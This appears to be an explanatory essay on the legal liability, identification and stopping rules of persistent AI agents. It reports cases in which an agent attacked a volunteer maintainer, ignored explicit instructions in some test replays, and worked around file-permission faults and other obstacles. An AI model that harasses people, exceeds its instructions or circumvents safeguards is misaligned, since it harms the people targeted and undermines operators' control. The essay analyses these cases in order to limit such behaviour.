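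The experiment supports the claim that agents adapt to technical faults, but nobody told the agent to stop. Claude Code also designed the experiment, ran it and did the first evaluation with little human steering, so I would want it repeated before a court relied on it. Gervais and Nay mainly have in mind companies that release agents into finance, healthcare or contact with children. It may be harder to prove that someone who left an agent running at home was reckless. Gervais and Nay would keep criminal law as a last resort and rely more on civil liability.

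*Acting with AI (2026)* proposes dividing responsibility differently, based on the log of what the user and the agent wrote. If nothing in the log connects the user's goal to the harm, and the agent changed goals without the user's knowledge, the developer is liable instead of the user. That seems fair to someone like Andrew, who only wanted a place in a gym class, but it could also reward people for not paying attention. The operator in the matplotlib case, whose statement Shambaugh published, described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". A log like that contains few instructions to do harm and few attempts to prevent it. Gervais and Nay reach nearly the opposite result for ordinary civil claims, because agency law usually makes people who delegate broad discretion bear the risk of how the agent uses it.

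In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, Public.Law). The defendant can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, call the law narrow and note that it doesn't make anyone liable without fault. An operator could still argue, for example, that nobody would expect a coding agent to attack a volunteer, though each publicised case weakens that argument.

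The answer is clearer in contract law. Hoffman, a law professor, quotes the official comment on a statute that 49 US states have adopted: the intention a contract requires "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Criminal law has more of a gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind (2026)* finds that there may be no one to hold responsible when an AI directs a crime, and considers duties for developers, deployers and users. However, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026), a June 2026 executive order makes AI-enabled hacking a priority for federal prosecutors, which means looking for the people behind agents.

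### Finding the operator

Holding operators responsible is of little use if the victim can't find out who runs the agent. *Who Owns This Agent? (2026)* describes this problem for several kinds of misuse. A romance scam victim sees only the invented person, and the owner of a website under attack sees only the requests. Neither has a direct way to trace the agent to its operator.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerned a milder version of the problem. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity not to use its AI products in the store, and Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, was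 accessing Amazon's site, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon's servers. Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken the main US anti-hacking law.

EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision because users operate the tool. The decision is narrow, since the judges left open what would happen if a company's own servers contacted the site, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. For now, though, a website that has refused agents can't count on the anti-hacking law to make those agents identify themselves.

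Several proposals would make AI agents easier to identify. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill, would have the government's standards institute identify technical standards for how agents authenticate themselves to online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. *How to Count AIs (2026)* proposes a new legal entity, the A-corp, so that courts could tell which agent did what and attach liability to it. These ideas would help most with careless operators and companies. A stalker has a strong reason to run an unregistered agent, so registration protects the target only if websites can recognise unregistered agents and turn them away.

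### Teaching an agent to stop

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing agents to obey the law. That would build part of the limit into the agent, so it could work even if nobody was watching.

Some of the documents developers publish on how their models should behave already address when to stop. OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec calls for an agreed scope before a model works with a lot of autonomy. The scope covers acceptable side effects, such as how much time and money the model may spend, and when the model must ask for approval. The scope must also include a "shutdown timer", after which the model stops unless someone confirms a new scope. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude states that it is better to report that a task can't be done than to get around a safeguard. If Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running,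 it may bring the work to an "orderly close".

A timer or a spending cap makes a person decide whether to keep going, as tiredness used to. At $1.50 an hour, a $20 cap would stop an agent after about 13 hours. With a one-day timer, the matplotlib operator would have had to decide about six times to keep the agent running after its attack. A determined operator can automate the renewals, so these limits help mainly with people who have lost interest.

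Teaching an agent to accept a refusal is harder, because many obstacles aren't refusals. A file permission error, one of the faults in Gervais and Nay's experiment, may mean that someone set up the computer badly or that the owner wants the file left alone. If developers reward an agent for getting around mistaken restrictions, it may also learn to get around deliberate ones. A written "no" from a person is much less ambiguous and would be a sensible place for an agent to stop by default.

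Tests suggest that agents follow an explicit limit better than one they have to infer. In the replays of Mythos 5's attack, telling the agent not to attack worked far better than telling it that the maintainer was a real outsider, but the instruction still failed 12% of the time. Across ten independent runs with that failure rate, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. Instructions can also make things worse, as pushing agents to finish impossible tasks did.

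Asking a person before escalating helps only if the person considers the question. The matplotlib operator mostly told the agent to decide for itself. A model without access to earlier chats also can't detect a pattern of requests that spans them. One message to a former partner may look harmless even if it is the fiftieth. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly notes that if an agent is punished one chat at a time, the user can open a new chat or account and commit the same crime again.

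### Persistence worth protecting

A rule that made everyone give up early would also do harm. Patients may have to appeal several times before an insurer pays for treatment, and the new result on the zeta function came after 650 failed ideas. Choi lost nearly everywhere but turned out to be owed $6,838 in vacation pay. TechSpot quotes a US appeals judge, Michael Scudder, who sees "great promise" in AI for people who can't afford a lawyer. Many of them, like the petty wrongdoer, used to give up because the process was exhausting.

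A fair rule would have to separate these people from others whose behaviour looks similar.

| Useful persistence | Harmful persistence that resembles it | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematician tries hundreds of ideas | A fraudster tests forged documents on a private copy of a model | Purpose, since nobody receives the attempts in either case |
| A security researcher tests a company's software | A hacker attacks the same software | The company's consent |
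| A patient appeals a denied claim | A fraudster resubmits a false one | Whether the claim is true |
| A journalist repeats a request for records | A person with a grudge floods the office | Purpose, and sometimes only the number of requests |

A useful first test for whether to limit an agent's attempts is whether they are directed at anyone. An agent working on a proof bothers nobody, so nobody needs protection from repeated attempts. But the test can miss later harm, because a search for tax loopholes also affects nobody until someone uses what it finds.

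Consent works well for security research and for private individuals. The debt-collection rule already uses it, since calls that a person has agreed to don't count towards the cap. Consent doesn't work for insurers and public offices, because many would gladly agree to receive fewer appeals even though they have a duty to answer them.

People often care most about purpose, but it is hard to establish. A stalker can tell a model that they are a journalist, and an office may call a request vexatious because it is inconvenient. In *Kennedy*, a 2026 case covered in Irwin Mitchell's *Key FOI developments from 2025*, a tribunal overturned a public authority's decision to refuse a request as vexatious. Unlike judges, who can hear evidence about purpose before deciding, a model usually has only its user's word.

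A more workable test seems to be whether the recipient is free to refuse. If so, as with a former partner or a volunteer maintainer, an agent can stop at the first clear refusal. If the recipient has a duty to answer, the procedure can set the limit. US health insurance appeals already work roughly like this, with an appeal to the insurer and then a review by an independent organisation. An agent could help a patient through every stage and stop after the last one.

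Norms on how long to keep trying don't always fit journalism. A minister has no duty to answer a reporter who phones every day after the press office has declined to comment, but the public may still need the answer. A human probably has to decide when to stop calling.
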